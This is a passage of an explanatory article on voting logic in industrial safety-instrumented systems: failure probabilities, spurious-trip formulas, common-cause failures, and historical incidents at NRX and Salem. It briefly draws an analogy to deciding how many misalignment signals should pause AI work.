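# Voting logic in safety-instrumented systems and how many misalignment signals should pause AI work

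## What is a safety-instrumented system, and in what two ways can it fail?

A safety-instrumented system is the automatic equipment that shuts down a dangerous process when its sensors show that the process has left safe limits. Refineries, chemical works, offshore platforms and power stations use these systems, usually keeping them separate from the controls that run the plant day to day. The sensors measure pressure, temperature, level or flow. The system rarely has to act, but when a reading crosses a set limit, it closes a valve, opens a vent or stops a motor.

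Sensors break, so engineers often install two or three to take a measurement that needs only one. They must then decide how many sensors have to agree before the plant shuts down. This rule is called voting logic. If one sensor is enough to trigger a shutdown, the plant will very probably stop when there is danger, but it will also stop whenever a sensor wrongly signals danger. If all the sensors must agree, false shutdowns are rare, but a single dead sensor can leave the plant unprotected. AI developers now face a similar question. Several imperfect methods can suggest that a model is pursuing aims its developer did not intend, and someone has to decide how many of these signals should halt work on it. Industrial engineers have worked on their version of the problem since the 1950s.

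### One protective action, from sensor to valve

A safety-instrumented system might protect a vessel fed by a gas line, where an upstream fault could raise the pressure enough to burst the vessel. A pressure transmitter on the vessel sends an electric signal to a logic solver, which may be a set of relays or a specially built computer. The logic solver compares the signal with a limit called the trip setpoint. While the pressure is below the setpoint, the logic solver powers a small solenoid valve, which keeps compressed air in the actuator of a large shutdown valve on the feed line. The air holds the shutdown valve open against a spring. When the pressure passes the setpoint, the logic solver cuts the power, the solenoid valve releases the air, and the spring closes the shutdown valve, stopping the flow of gas into the vessel.

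That chain, from the sensor through the logic to the final element (here, the valve), is one safety-instrumented function (SIF), which performs a single automatic protective action. One system usually carries out many functions. A demand is a dangerous condition that the function is meant to respond to, and a trip is the shutdown.

Engineers specify what a safety function must do, based on a hazard analysis, and how reliably it must do it, based on a risk assessment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which writes the main standards in this field, gives an example in a set of introductory slides. A valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

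### The standards and their four levels

The parent standard is IEC 61508, currently published as the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It applies to any safety function carried out by electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry, with a few exclusions such as medical equipment that has its own standard. Of its seven parts, the first sets general requirements, the second and third deal with hardware and software, the fourth defines terms, and the rest give methods and guidance. It covers the whole life of a system, from first concept to decommissioning. The plant owner must work out from the risk how dependable each safety function has to be, because the standard does not specify this.

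IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries, such as oil, gas and chemicals. Related standards cover machinery, nuclear power and electric drives. A manufacturer can build a transmitter or a logic solver to IEC 61508 and sell it in all of these markets.

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in April 2010 to replace the first edition of 1998. Part 1 of the third edition is still in development, and voting on it closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates members to the British standards committee, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition will clarify the standard's scope regarding artificial intelligence and add definitions of three classes of software technology that the IEC relates to AI. Part 1 of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017. Resellers now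 offer the standard as "IEC 61511:2026", which is a bundle of the existing parts and two older technical reports (IEC, 2026), not a new edition.

Both standards grade dependability in four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that seldom have to act, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), which is the chance, averaged over time, that the function does not act when a demand comes. Engineers use an average because the chance is lowest just after a successful test and rises as hidden faults have more time to appear. The reciprocal of PFDavg is the risk-reduction factor.

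| Safety integrity level | PFDavg | Risk-reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The factor of 150 in the pressure-vessel example therefore means a PFDavg of about 0.0067, or one missed demand in 150, which puts the function in SIL 2. In another example on the IEC slides, a hazard would kill one person about every ten years without protection, and a function with a factor of 80 reduces that to one death every 800 years. One slide places the 80 in the SIL 2 band, but a factor of 80 falls in SIL 1 according to the table beside it. The level applies to the whole function, so a "SIL 3 transmitter" wired to a poor valve does not make a SIL 3 function.

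PFDavg suits what the standards call low-demand operation, in which demands come no more than once a year. A high-pressure trip, for example, may go decades before it is needed. But a device that keeps a motor below a safe speed may have to act every day, and some protection, such as railway signalling, works continuously. In these cases, a demand will probably occur before a test can find a hidden fault, so PFDavg is no longer useful. For high-demand and continuous operation, the standards instead use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

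The IEC standard also limits the reliability anyone may claim for a single safety system. The claimed PFDavg may not be below 0.00001, and the claimed hourly rate may not be below one dangerous failure in a billion hours (roughly 114,000 years). According to the standard, these limits reflect what designers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems.

### Two ways to fail

The function on the gas vessel can fail by leaving the valve open when the pressure is too high. It can also fail by closing the valve when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious, false or nuisance trip.

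The faults behind these outcomes divide the same way. A dangerous failure prevents a channel, which is one sensor or other element that can vote for a trip by itself, from casting that vote. If dirt plugs the thin tube between vessel and transmitter, for example, the transmitter keeps reporting the old pressure. A shutdown valve that has stood open for two years may have seized. A safe failure pushes the system toward a trip when none is needed, as when a transmitter drifts upward and reads too high, or a solenoid coil burns out and the valve shuts. "Safe" refers only to the hazard in question, since the plant still stops and somebody has to restart it.

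Engineers also classify failures by whether they are detected. In a detected failure, such as a transmitter signal leaving its normal range, automatic diagnostics can catch the fault and maintenance staff can then repair it. The plugged tube gives a plausible reading, so diagnostics may miss it, and the fault stays hidden until a proof test (a periodic test for hidden dangerous failures) or a real demand exposes it. Dangerous undetected failures like this account for much of a typical low-demand function's PFDavg.

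In the gas-vessel design, many faults already lead to a safe state. Power holds the shutdown valve open, so a cut wire, a blown fuse or a lost air supply closes it. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip. If the logic solver instead had to send power to close the valve, a cut wire would disable the protection, possibly without anyone noticing. The drawback of de-energise-to-trip is more spurious trips, because every interruption of the supply stops the plant. IEC 61508 is not based on the concept of "fail safe". Its first edition described the concept as useful where a device is simple and its failure modes are well understood, but unsuitable for a standard that also has to cover complex computers. The second edition permits designers to use it if they meet the other requirements.

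The integrity levels are based only on missed trips. A function that shuts the plant down every week for no reason could still qualify for SIL 3, because spurious trips are not counted in PFDavg. The plant's owner has to set a separate limit on the spurious trip rate (STR), the expected number of false trips per unit of time.

The standards separate random hardware failures, which come from wear and ageing, from systematic failures, which people introduce through a wrong specification, a software error or bad maintenance. The IEC slides cite a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 44% of the primary causes to the specification, and more than 60% to work done before the system entered service, though the sample is too small for the exact shares to be reliable. Systematic failures can affect several devices at once: three transmitters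 with the same wrong setpoint will agree and all be wrong. According to the standard, systematic failures generally can't be assigned a probability, so designers who follow its prescribed methods may treat the numerical target as met.

### What the voting notation means

Engineers write a voting rule as MooN (M out of N), meaning the system trips when at least M of its N channels vote to trip. A single channel is 1oo1. The common alternatives respond quite differently to one bad channel, which may either stick, so that it can no longer vote for a trip, or vote for a trip when nothing is wrong.

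| Rule | One channel sticks, then a demand comes | One channel cries wolf | Hardware fault tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | No trip | Spurious trip | 0 |
| 1oo2 | The other channel trips the plant | Spurious trip | 1 |
| 2oo2 | No trip, since the good channel cannot act alone | The plant runs on | 0 |
| 2oo3 | The two good channels trip the plant | The plant runs on | 1 |

Hardware fault tolerance, in the last column, is the number of dangerous hardware faults an arrangement can have and still respond to a demand. For MooN it equals N minus M. The standards set a minimum tolerance for each integrity level, so a designer normally cannot reach the top levels with a single channel, however reliable it is claimed to be.

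1oo2 and 2oo3 both tolerate one dangerous fault, but the third sensor in 2oo3 also prevents a single false vote from causing a trip, which the tolerance figure leaves out. The two rules also don't protect equally well. Two stuck channels defeat either one, but 2oo3 has three pairs of channels that could stick and 1oo2 has only one. The formulas for PFDavg quantify this difference.

In a relay circuit, the wiring sets the voting rule. Pearson's 1968 paper from Canada's Chalk River laboratory, *Control System Philosophy from the Nuclear Reactor Field*, shows the basic layouts for systems that trip when the current stops. If three switches are in series, opening any one of them breaks the circuit, so the rule is 1oo3. If they are in parallel, all three must open, so the rule is 3oo3. For 2oo3, each switch works two contacts, and the six contacts can be wired as three parallel branches, one for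 each pair of switches. Opening one switch cuts two branches, and opening either of the others cuts the third.

### How two-out-of-three voting came to Chalk River

Pearson's laboratory had learned about both kinds of failure from one research reactor, NRX, which started up at Chalk River, Ontario, in July 1947. To stop it, the protection system released 18 rods of boron carbide, which absorbs neutrons, and compressed air drove them into the core. The rods fitted tightly in their guide tubes. *Performance of the NRX Shut-Off Rods* (Manson, 1965) reports that a slight misalignment or a little rust or dirt made them stick. *Control and Safety in the Operation of the NRX and NRU Reactors* (Breckon and Collins, 1962) reports 62 rod failures in the first five years, about one a month, all of them jams.

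On 12 December 1952, while the staff were preparing an experiment at low power, some of the raised rods failed to go fully in when released, and operator errors made the problem worse. According to nuclearfaq.ca's *Safety and Liability*, power surged to between 60 and 90 megawatts in a reactor rated at 30, and several experimental fuel rods without enough cooling ruptured and melted. The staff ended the surge by draining the heavy water, which slows the neutrons and so keeps the chain reaction going. Nobody was hurt, but the core was wrecked and the reactor stood idle for over a year.

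Better voting would not have prevented this, because the jammed rods were final elements. The engineers added a second, independent means of shutdown. From May 1956, six new rods hung on cables and fell under gravity when a clutch lost power. The same signal automatically dumped the heavy water. Manson found six faulty rod operations in 1,624 shutdowns between May 1956 and June 1965.

The instruments had the opposite problem, because they shut the reactor down too often. In the original scheme, any single instrument could stop the reactor, whether it had detected danger or had broken, and NRX tripped about 275 times a year. But part of the same circuit needed power to trip, so a power failure disabled it. In 1958, the engineers finished a two-year conversion that triplicated the instruments and arranged the trip circuits in three separate channels. One open channel raised an alarm, and two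 had to open before the reactor shut down.

By 1961 the count had fallen to 63 trips a year, though not only because of voting. The less important trips had been inactive below 1% of full power since 1954, and automatic start-up, also introduced in 1958, had made trips for a too-rapid rise in power rare. Breckon and Collins do not say how much each change contributed.

They ranked another advantage first, which was that staff could now take one channel out of service for repair, or test it from end to end, while the reactor was running. Staff tested the three power-control channels every day for a year and found so few faults that they switched to weekly tests in 1959. By 1962 they were considering monthly tests.

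Canada's later power reactors, the CANDU type, kept the two-out-of-three rule. In *Nuclear Safety and Reliability*, course notes on those reactors, Meneley (2003) lists a target of less than one spurious trip a year and classes it as an operating requirement rather than a safety one. He also writes that any rule needing more than one vote trips less reliably than a rule needing only one, and that designers accept this to keep the reactor running.

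## How does the number of votes change missed trips and false trips?

Each extra vote a rule requires makes a trip less likely, whether or not there is danger. Engineers calculate how much less likely from how often a single channel has each kind of failure and how long the failure lasts before someone fixes it.

Suppose each pressure transmitter on the gas vessel develops a dangerous undetected failure once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years, and technicians test it every year. Suppose each transmitter also votes for a trip by mistake twice in a million hours, or about once in 57 years, and a repair takes 24 hours. These figures are illustrative, but *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026), course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), treats dangerous failure rates of this order as typical and works through an example with the same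 rate and yearly test.

The simplest formulas also need some assumptions, which Lundteigen and Rausand list in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. The formulas assume that all the channels in a group are identical and fail independently, and that technicians test them all at the same time. They also assume that hidden dangerous failures cause nearly all the lost protection and occur at a constant rate, so an old transmitter is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Finally, they assume that each test finds every hidden fault, though real tests sometimes miss faults, and that each repair leaves the channel as good as new.

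### Missed trips with one channel and with two

If λ (lambda) is the rate of dangerous undetected failures, the chance that a transmitter has silently failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises almost linearly until the next test, at time τ (tau), when it reaches λτ. Technicians then repair any fault they find, and the chance drops to zero and starts rising again.

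PFDavg is the average height of that saw-tooth. Since each tooth is a triangle, the average is half the peak:

PFDavg (1oo1) = λτ / 2

In the example, λτ is one millionth times 8,760 hours, or 0.00876. Half of that is 0.0044, so the transmitter would miss about one demand in 228. It is also dead for that share of the time, which averages about 38 hours a year. In more than 99 years out of 100 the transmitter does not fail, and in the remaining year it stays dead for about six months.

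Now add a second transmitter and let either one trip the plant. A 1oo2 pair misses a demand only if both have failed. The chance of that at time t is λt times λt, or λ²t². To get the average, engineers add up this quantity over the whole interval and divide by the interval's length. The average of t² between 0 and τ is τ²/3, so:

PFDavg (1oo2) = (λτ)² / 3

That gives 0.000026, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 170 times better than one transmitter.

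The factor 1/3 is also the average fraction of the year for which the pair is dead if both transmitters fail. The chance that both fail during the year is (λτ)². The two failures happen at random times, which on average divide the year into three equal parts. The pair works as long as at least one transmitter does, so it is dead only for the last third. By the same reasoning, a single transmitter that fails during the year is dead for the last half of it on average, and a 1oo3 group whose three transmitters all fail is dead for the last quarter.

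Multiplying the two transmitters' PFDavg figures, without averaging the product over time, gives (λτ/2)², or (λτ)²/4, which is a quarter too low. *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, another set of slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, corrects this by multiplying the result by 4/3 for two channels and by 2 for three, so the error grows as redundancy increases.

The shortcut fails because technicians test both transmitters on the same day. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a chapter of NTNU course notes, explains the effect. Hidden faults are most common late in the test interval, so if someone finds one transmitter dead, the next test is probably near and the other transmitter is more likely to be dead too. The shared test schedule alone causes this correlation, even though nothing physical connects the two devices.

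If technicians test the second transmitter halfway through the first one's test interval, the pair's PFDavg falls by 38%, to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ in the example, without any extra tests or equipment.

### Where the factor of three comes from

If both transmitters must agree before the plant trips (2oo2), the function is lost when either one fails. The chance that at least one has failed by time t is about 2λt, which averages λτ over the interval. The PFDavg is therefore 0.0088, twice that of a single transmitter, so adding the second transmitter reduces protection.

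A 2oo3 group loses its protection when both transmitters in any of its three pairs have failed. Each pair behaves like a 1oo2 group and contributes (λτ)²/3, so:

PFDavg (2oo3) = 3 × (λτ)² / 3 = (λτ)²

The result is 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is three times the 1oo2 figure and 1/57 of the figure for one transmitter. Adding the pairs overcounts the rare case in which all three transmitters have failed, but the error is negligible at these failure rates.

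Larger groups follow the same pattern. A 1oo3 group fails only when all three channels are dead, which gives (λτ)³/4, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. A 2oo4 group can still find two working channels after two have died, so it takes three failures to defeat it. Four different sets of three channels can fail, and each contributes (λτ)³/4, so the total is (λτ)³, or 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. Reliability engineers call such a smallest disabling combination a minimal cut set. For any MooN group, each minimal cut set has N − M + 1 channels in it, and the general formula is the number of such sets times the contribution of each:

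PFDavg (MooN) = C(N, N−M+1) × (λτ)^(N−M+1) / (N−M+2)

Here C(N, N−M+1) is the number of ways to choose N − M + 1 channels from N.

If the two channels in a pair have different failure rates λ₁ and λ₂, the formula uses λ₁λ₂ in place of λ², and a 2oo3 group still adds up its three pairs. Suppose one of three transmitters has ten times the failure rate of the others. Under 2oo3, the PFDavg rises from 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, because the worse transmitter belongs to two of the three pairs. The two good transmitters alone, under 1oo2, would miss about a twentieth as many demands but would trip the plant falsely more often.

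### How far the simple formulas hold

Part 6 of IEC 61508 gets the same results with a different calculation. *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that Part 6 multiplies the rate at which a voted group fails by the average time the group then stays failed. In a 1oo2 pair, one of the channels fails at a rate of 2λ and stays failed for τ/2 on average. The chance that the other channel also fails in that time is λτ/2, so the pair fails at a rate of λ²τ. The pair then stays failed for τ/3 on average, so the product is again (λτ)²/3.

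This longer method lets engineers add repair times to the dead times. In the example, a 24-hour repair raises the 1oo2 figure by only about 1.4%, because a day is short compared with the months a fault can stay hidden.

The formulas approximate 1 − e^(−λt) as λt, which slightly overstates the chance of failure. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) compares PFDavg for single, 1oo2 and 2oo3 groups calculated with approximate equations, more elaborate than the ones above, against results from fault trees, Markov models and simulations. At modest failure rates, all the methods agreed to within about 1%. With higher failure rates, a longer test interval and tests that missed more faults, the equations gave a PFDavg for the 2oo3 group 28.5% higher than the simulations did.

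That error is on the cautious side. Brissaud and Oliveira expected it, because they consider their equations valid only when the failure rate times the relevant interval is below 0.1, and in the harsher cases this product reached 0.21 for faults that no proof test could find. In the gas-vessel example the product is 0.00876, so the approximation causes little error, far less than the assumption of independence does.

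A voting rule for the sensors also covers only part of the function. The logic solver and the valves have their own failure rates and perhaps their own voting. The function fails if any of the three parts fails, so engineers add their PFDavg figures. Lundteigen combines the same 2oo3 transmitters with one logic solver, which fails dangerously once in ten million hours, and two shutdown valves. Either valve can stop the flow, and each fails three times in a million hours. The sensors contribute 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, the logic solver 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the valves 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 7.4 × 10⁻⁴. (Her notes place this total in SIL 2, but according to the table in those notes it is SIL 3.) The sensors account for only about a tenth of the missed demands, so a fourth transmitter would hardly help.

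### The mirror rule

To calculate false trips, engineers instead ask how many channels must behave properly for the plant to keep running. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of two shutdown valves, one after the other on the same pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency by closing, but both must stay open to keep it going on an ordinary day. The valves are therefore a 1oo2 group for stopping the flow and a 2oo2 group for keeping it going.

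A MooN system trips when M of its N channels vote to trip, whether or not the votes are correct. It avoids a false trip only if at most M − 1 channels vote falsely, so at least N − M + 1 channels must not vote to trip. A system that is MooN for tripping is therefore (N−M+1)ooN for avoiding false trips. In Ye's example, two false votes would trip a 2oo5 group, so four of its five sensors must not vote to trip, which makes it 4oo5 for avoiding false trips.

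This rule pairs 1oo2 with 2oo2, and 1oo3 with 3oo3. It pairs 2oo3 with itself, since 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a note from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, describes a 2oo3 group as three 1oo2 systems for safety and three 2oo2 systems for avoiding false trips.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, put the same idea in terms of fault tolerance. The hardware fault tolerance of a MooN group is N − M, and its tolerance for false votes is M − 1. The two add up to N − 1, so each channel after the first lets the group tolerate one more fault, and M determines how that total is divided between dead channels and false votes. A 2oo4 group, for example, tolerates two dead channels and one false vote.

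### Calculating the false trips

*Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes three events that plant staff often treat as one. In a spurious operation, one element acts without a demand, such as a transmitter that reads too high. In a spurious trip, the whole function acts without a demand. In a spurious shutdown, the process stops, wholly or partly, without a demand. The spurious trip rate counts trips of the function, so a false vote from one element adds to it only if the function trips.

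IEC 61511 requires a limit on the spurious trip rate, but Ye points out that neither it nor IEC 61508 gives a formula for calculating the rate. Engineers therefore take formulas from textbooks, industry handbooks and technical reports.

The formula for a rule that needs only one vote is simple. Let λₛ be the rate at which a channel votes falsely. Any of the N channels can trip the plant by itself, so the false trips of all the channels add up:

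STR (1ooN) = N × λₛ

One transmitter in the example causes two false trips per million hours, or 0.0175 a year. A 1oo2 arrangement causes twice as many, 0.035 a year, and 1oo3 causes 0.053.

When two votes are needed, a false trip happens if one channel votes falsely and another does the same before staff finish repairing the first. If r is the repair time, the chance that a particular channel is awaiting repair for a false vote at any given moment is about λₛr. In the example, this is 0.000002 × 24, or 0.000048.

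In a 2oo2 pair, false votes arrive at a rate of 2λₛ, and each one causes a trip only if the other channel is already voting falsely. The rate of false trips is therefore 2λₛ × λₛr, or 2λₛ²r. In a 2oo3 group, false votes arrive at a rate of 3λₛ, and either of two other channels could complete the pair, so the rate is 3λₛ × 2λₛr, or 6λₛ²r. For 2oo4, the same argument gives 4λₛ × 3λₛr, or 12λₛ²r. The general formula for independent channels is:

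STR (MooN) = N × C(N−1, M−1) × λₛ^M × r^(M−1)

The repair time appears here in place of the test interval τ, which dominates the formulas for missed trips. Ye explains that diagnostics, routine inspection or the trip itself will reveal most of the failures that contribute to a false trip. A transmitter that signals a trip usually draws attention at once, while a dead one can go unnoticed for a year.

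Because of this difference, requiring a second vote reduces false trips much more than adding a second channel reduces missed trips. Going from 1oo1 to 1oo2 divides missed trips by about 170, while going from 1oo1 to 2oo2 divides false trips by about 10,000.

The benefit depends on someone responding quickly to a lone vote. If nobody noticed a false vote in the 2oo3 group until the yearly test, Ye's formula for unrevealed failures, with the mirror rule applied, would give a false-trip rate of 3λₛ²τ. That is 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ false trips a year, or about 180 times the rate with a one-day repair. An AI developer who waits for a second misalignment signal before pausing would likewise depend on someone quickly investigating the first.

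### Two other sources of false trips

Faulty channels are not the only cause of false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand's slides on spurious trips add two more.

In a false demand, the sensors work correctly but respond to something other than the danger. A flame detector may respond to the sun's reflection, or to a real flame that poses no danger, such as a welder's torch. Engineers estimate how often such events happen and add that rate to the spurious trip rate (STR). Voting helps little here, because two healthy detectors exposed to the same torch will probably both respond to it.

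Detected dangerous failures are the other source of false trips. The designer has to decide what the system does when diagnostics find that a channel can no longer vote. The system can carry on with the remaining channels or count the broken channel as a vote to trip. It may also shut the plant down once too many channels have known faults for it to respond to a demand. Counting a known fault as a vote or shutting down because of it protects the plant but causes more false trips.

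The published formulas differ partly because they treat detected failures differently. Rausand's textbook, which the NTNU slides follow, counts a trip from detected failures only when so many channels have failed that the function is disabled. The PDS method leaves these failures out of its simple formula. PDS is the Norwegian acronym for "reliability of computer-based safety systems", and the research institute SINTEF maintains the method with a group of oil companies, vendors and consultants. The International Society of Automation (ISA) adds the rate of detected dangerous failures to each channel's rate of false votes.

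Suppose each transmitter in the example also had one detected dangerous failure per million hours. For a 1oo2 pair, the textbook and PDS formulas would still give about 0.035 false trips a year, while ISA's formula would give 0.053. That is about 50% higher, a small difference compared with the factors of thousands between the voting rules.

Some differences between formulas are mistakes. Ye reports that the 2oo4 formula in ISA's 2002 technical report, *Safety Instrumented Functions (SIF)*, is wrong because it overlooks that a 2oo4 group avoids a false trip only if at least three of its four channels give no false signal (3oo4). A 2015 edition replaced that report. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) identified weaknesses in the existing formulas and proposed replacements.

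### All the rules side by side

The table applies the independent-channel formulas to the example. It counts only the sensors, and only false trips that come from false votes.

| Rule | PFDavg formula | PFDavg | STR formula | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | λₛ | 0.0175 |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2λₛ | 0.035 |
| 1oo3 | (λτ)³/4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3λₛ | 0.053 |
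| 2oo4 | (λτ)³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 12λₛ²r | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 2λₛ²r | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6λₛ²r | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

A single transmitter leaves the vessel unprotected for 38 hours in an average year and trips the plant falsely once in 57 years. A 1oo2 pair cuts the unprotected time to 13 minutes but trips falsely once in 29 years. A 2oo2 pair leaves the vessel unprotected for 77 hours, twice as long as a single transmitter, but almost never trips falsely. A 2oo3 group leaves it unprotected for 40 minutes and also almost never trips falsely.

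Kenexis calculates a similar table for a much less dependable device, with a PFDavg of 0.033 on its own, and the pattern is the same. Its 2oo3 group has three times the PFDavg of 1oo2 and three times the false trips of 2oo2, but it still has a lower PFDavg and fewer false trips than a single device.

On these numbers, 2oo3 looks like a good trade-off between missed demands and false trips, and 2oo4 looks better because it misses fewer demands with only twice the false trips. But the figures for 1oo3 and 2oo4 are below 10⁻⁵, the lowest PFDavg that anyone can claim under IEC 61508. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), SINTEF's handbook for the PDS method, warns that uncritical calculation can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures.

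The false-trip rates in the last two rows are about one in 600,000 years for 2oo2 and about one in 200,000 years for 2oo3. Both are unrealistically low because the formulas assume that the channels fail independently, so that two transmitters can vote falsely together only by coincidence.

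## How much protection is lost when channels fail together?

Two pressure transmitters on the gas vessel may read the pressure through the same small opening in the vessel wall, and dirt plugging that opening would disable both. Or a technician may calibrate both against the same faulty gauge. In either case, the second transmitter adds no protection. The formulas for independent channels leave out such failures.

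A common-cause failure occurs when several channels fail from one shared cause. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides that cause into two parts. The root cause is the reason a device failed, such as a faulty gauge or sand in a pipe. The coupling factor is the reason several devices failed, and it is always something they have in common, such as their design, their location or the people who maintain them. A faulty gauge does limited harm if each transmitter has its own technician and its own gauge.

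A shared cause can make channels fail at different times. In one of Rausand's examples, damp air makes every gas detector in a room more likely to fail, but the failures may come far apart. The danger for a voting group is that a second channel fails before a test finds the first failure.

### Both breakers at Salem

In February 1983, a common-cause failure disabled the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor at Salem, New Jersey. Electromagnets held the control rods above the core, and their current passed through two circuit breakers in series. Opening either breaker would drop the rods, so the breakers formed a 1oo2 pair. Each breaker had an undervoltage device that was meant to open it when the protection system cut power to the device. On 25 February, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system cut power to both devices, but neither breaker opened. An operator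 shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute.

Staff then checked the plant's computer records and found that both breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at nearly the same moment. The manual switch worked both times because it also powered a second coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not reach. Neither event damaged the reactor.

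Investigators from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced the failures to undervoltage devices that stuck, mainly because of poor maintenance and lubrication. The coupling factor was the breakers' shared design and maintenance. The breakers were designed to de-energise to trip, but this does not protect against a latch that sticks. The Commission later required plants with similar breakers to send the automatic signal to the second coil as well.

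### The beta factor

If engineers know of a shared cause and have data on it, they can enter it in the calculation as a separate event, typically something like the loss of a hydraulic supply that several valves depend on. They usually cover the remaining causes, which are too many or too obscure to list, with a single number. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* credits the most common method to K. N. Fleming, who introduced it in 1975. The method splits each channel's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part, and the beta factor (β) is the shared fraction. If β is 6%, six of every hundred dangerous failures of one transmitter also disable the others.

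The formulas for missed demands then have two terms:

PFDavg (1oo2) = [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

PFDavg (2oo3) = [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ / 2

The first term is the independent-channel formula with a slightly lower failure rate. The second is the formula for a single transmitter with failure rate βλ, because a cause that disables every channel at once makes the group behave like one device.

The second term soon dominates as beta rises, because it contains λτ while the first contains (λτ)². In the gas-vessel example, λτ is 0.00876, and shared failures reduce a 1oo2 pair's protection as much as independent failures do once beta reaches about 0.6%.

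### Scoring beta from a checklist

A new plant has no failure history, so designers usually estimate beta from a checklist. An early version by R. A. Humphreys, published in 1987, grades eight features of a design and its operation, including separation, similarity, procedures and training, from "a" (worst) to "e" (best). Each grade carries a score, and beta is the total score divided by 50,000. In the version that Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce, the worst grades on all eight features give a beta of about 30%, and the best give about 0.1%. Poor procedures add the most to beta, followed by poor separation. Humphreys based the weights on expert judgement.

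Annex D of IEC 61508-6 uses the same idea with 37 questions, each asking whether the plant has a particular protective measure. Twenty concern physical design, including separation and diversity. Ten concern procedures, training and other human matters, four concern the environment and three concern analysis. Each "yes" adds two scores, X and Y, to a total, and the designer looks up the beta for that total in a table. Beta ranges from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements, and from 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers. Failures detected by automatic diagnostics have a separate beta, calculated with extra weight on X.

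Even the best score gives a beta of 1%. At that value, the 1oo2 pair in the example has a PFDavg of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, and shared failures account for nearly two-thirds of it.

Rausand and Lundteigen list several objections to the checklist. Even the system's designers find some questions hard to answer, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated". The checklist gives a lot of credit for diversity, although some industries avoid it because unfamiliar equipment leads to maintenance errors. The standard does not explain the scores. Beta changes only when the total score passes a threshold, so improving one or two items may not change it, which gives plants little reason to make those improvements.

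### What maintenance records showed

Until 2015, the beta values in SINTEF's handbook for the PDS method came from expert judgement and nuclear-industry figures, because the oil industry had almost no data of its own. To collect some, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, offshore and onshore. Staff write these notifications when equipment needs attention, and the ones reviewed covered the previous three to four years at each site.

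SINTEF staff and the operator's specialists classified each notification in review meetings that lasted three to five days. They concentrated on dangerous undetected failures. They counted a common-cause event when two or more devices of the same type failed from the same root cause and the failures were discovered in the same test, or at about the same time in operation. This definition is broader than the one in IEC 61508, which requires the shared failure to disable the whole system. Two dead channels in a 2oo4 group would count in the field study but not under the standard.

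| Equipment | Beta in 2013 handbook | New beta | Dangerous undetected failures that came in common-cause events | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% | 23 of 44 (52%) | 458 |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% | 32 of 112 (29%) | 1,746 |
| Fire detectors | 7% | 15% | 19 of 65 (29%) | 5,921 |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% | 20 of 74 (27%) | 2,239 |
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% | 68 of 279 (24%) | 1,120 |
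| Blowdown valves | 5% | 12% | 17 of 73 (23%) | 228 |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% | 32 of 148 (22%) | 2,356 |

In every group, the new beta is at least twice the old one. The groups had 795 dangerous undetected failures in total, and 211 of them (27%) occurred in 55 common-cause events, which disabled an average of nearly four devices each.

Many events began with a human decision or mistake. Nine level transmitters failed together because their measuring principle did not suit the vessels. Three pressure transmitters had their range set the wrong way round. Ten emergency valves on one facility's risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, would not close at low pressure because of oxidised gaskets and creased springs. Other events had environmental causes, such as clogged tubing on three neighbouring pressure transmitters. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test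 and failed again two years later, but staff did not investigate the cause further. The reviewers found that staff had not registered many of the multiple failures as common-cause failures.

### How firm the new values are

A count of failures does not give a beta directly, and Hauge and colleagues tried three ways of calculating it. They had 54 level transmitter failures, of which 41 were single and 13 came in three events of nine, two and two failures.

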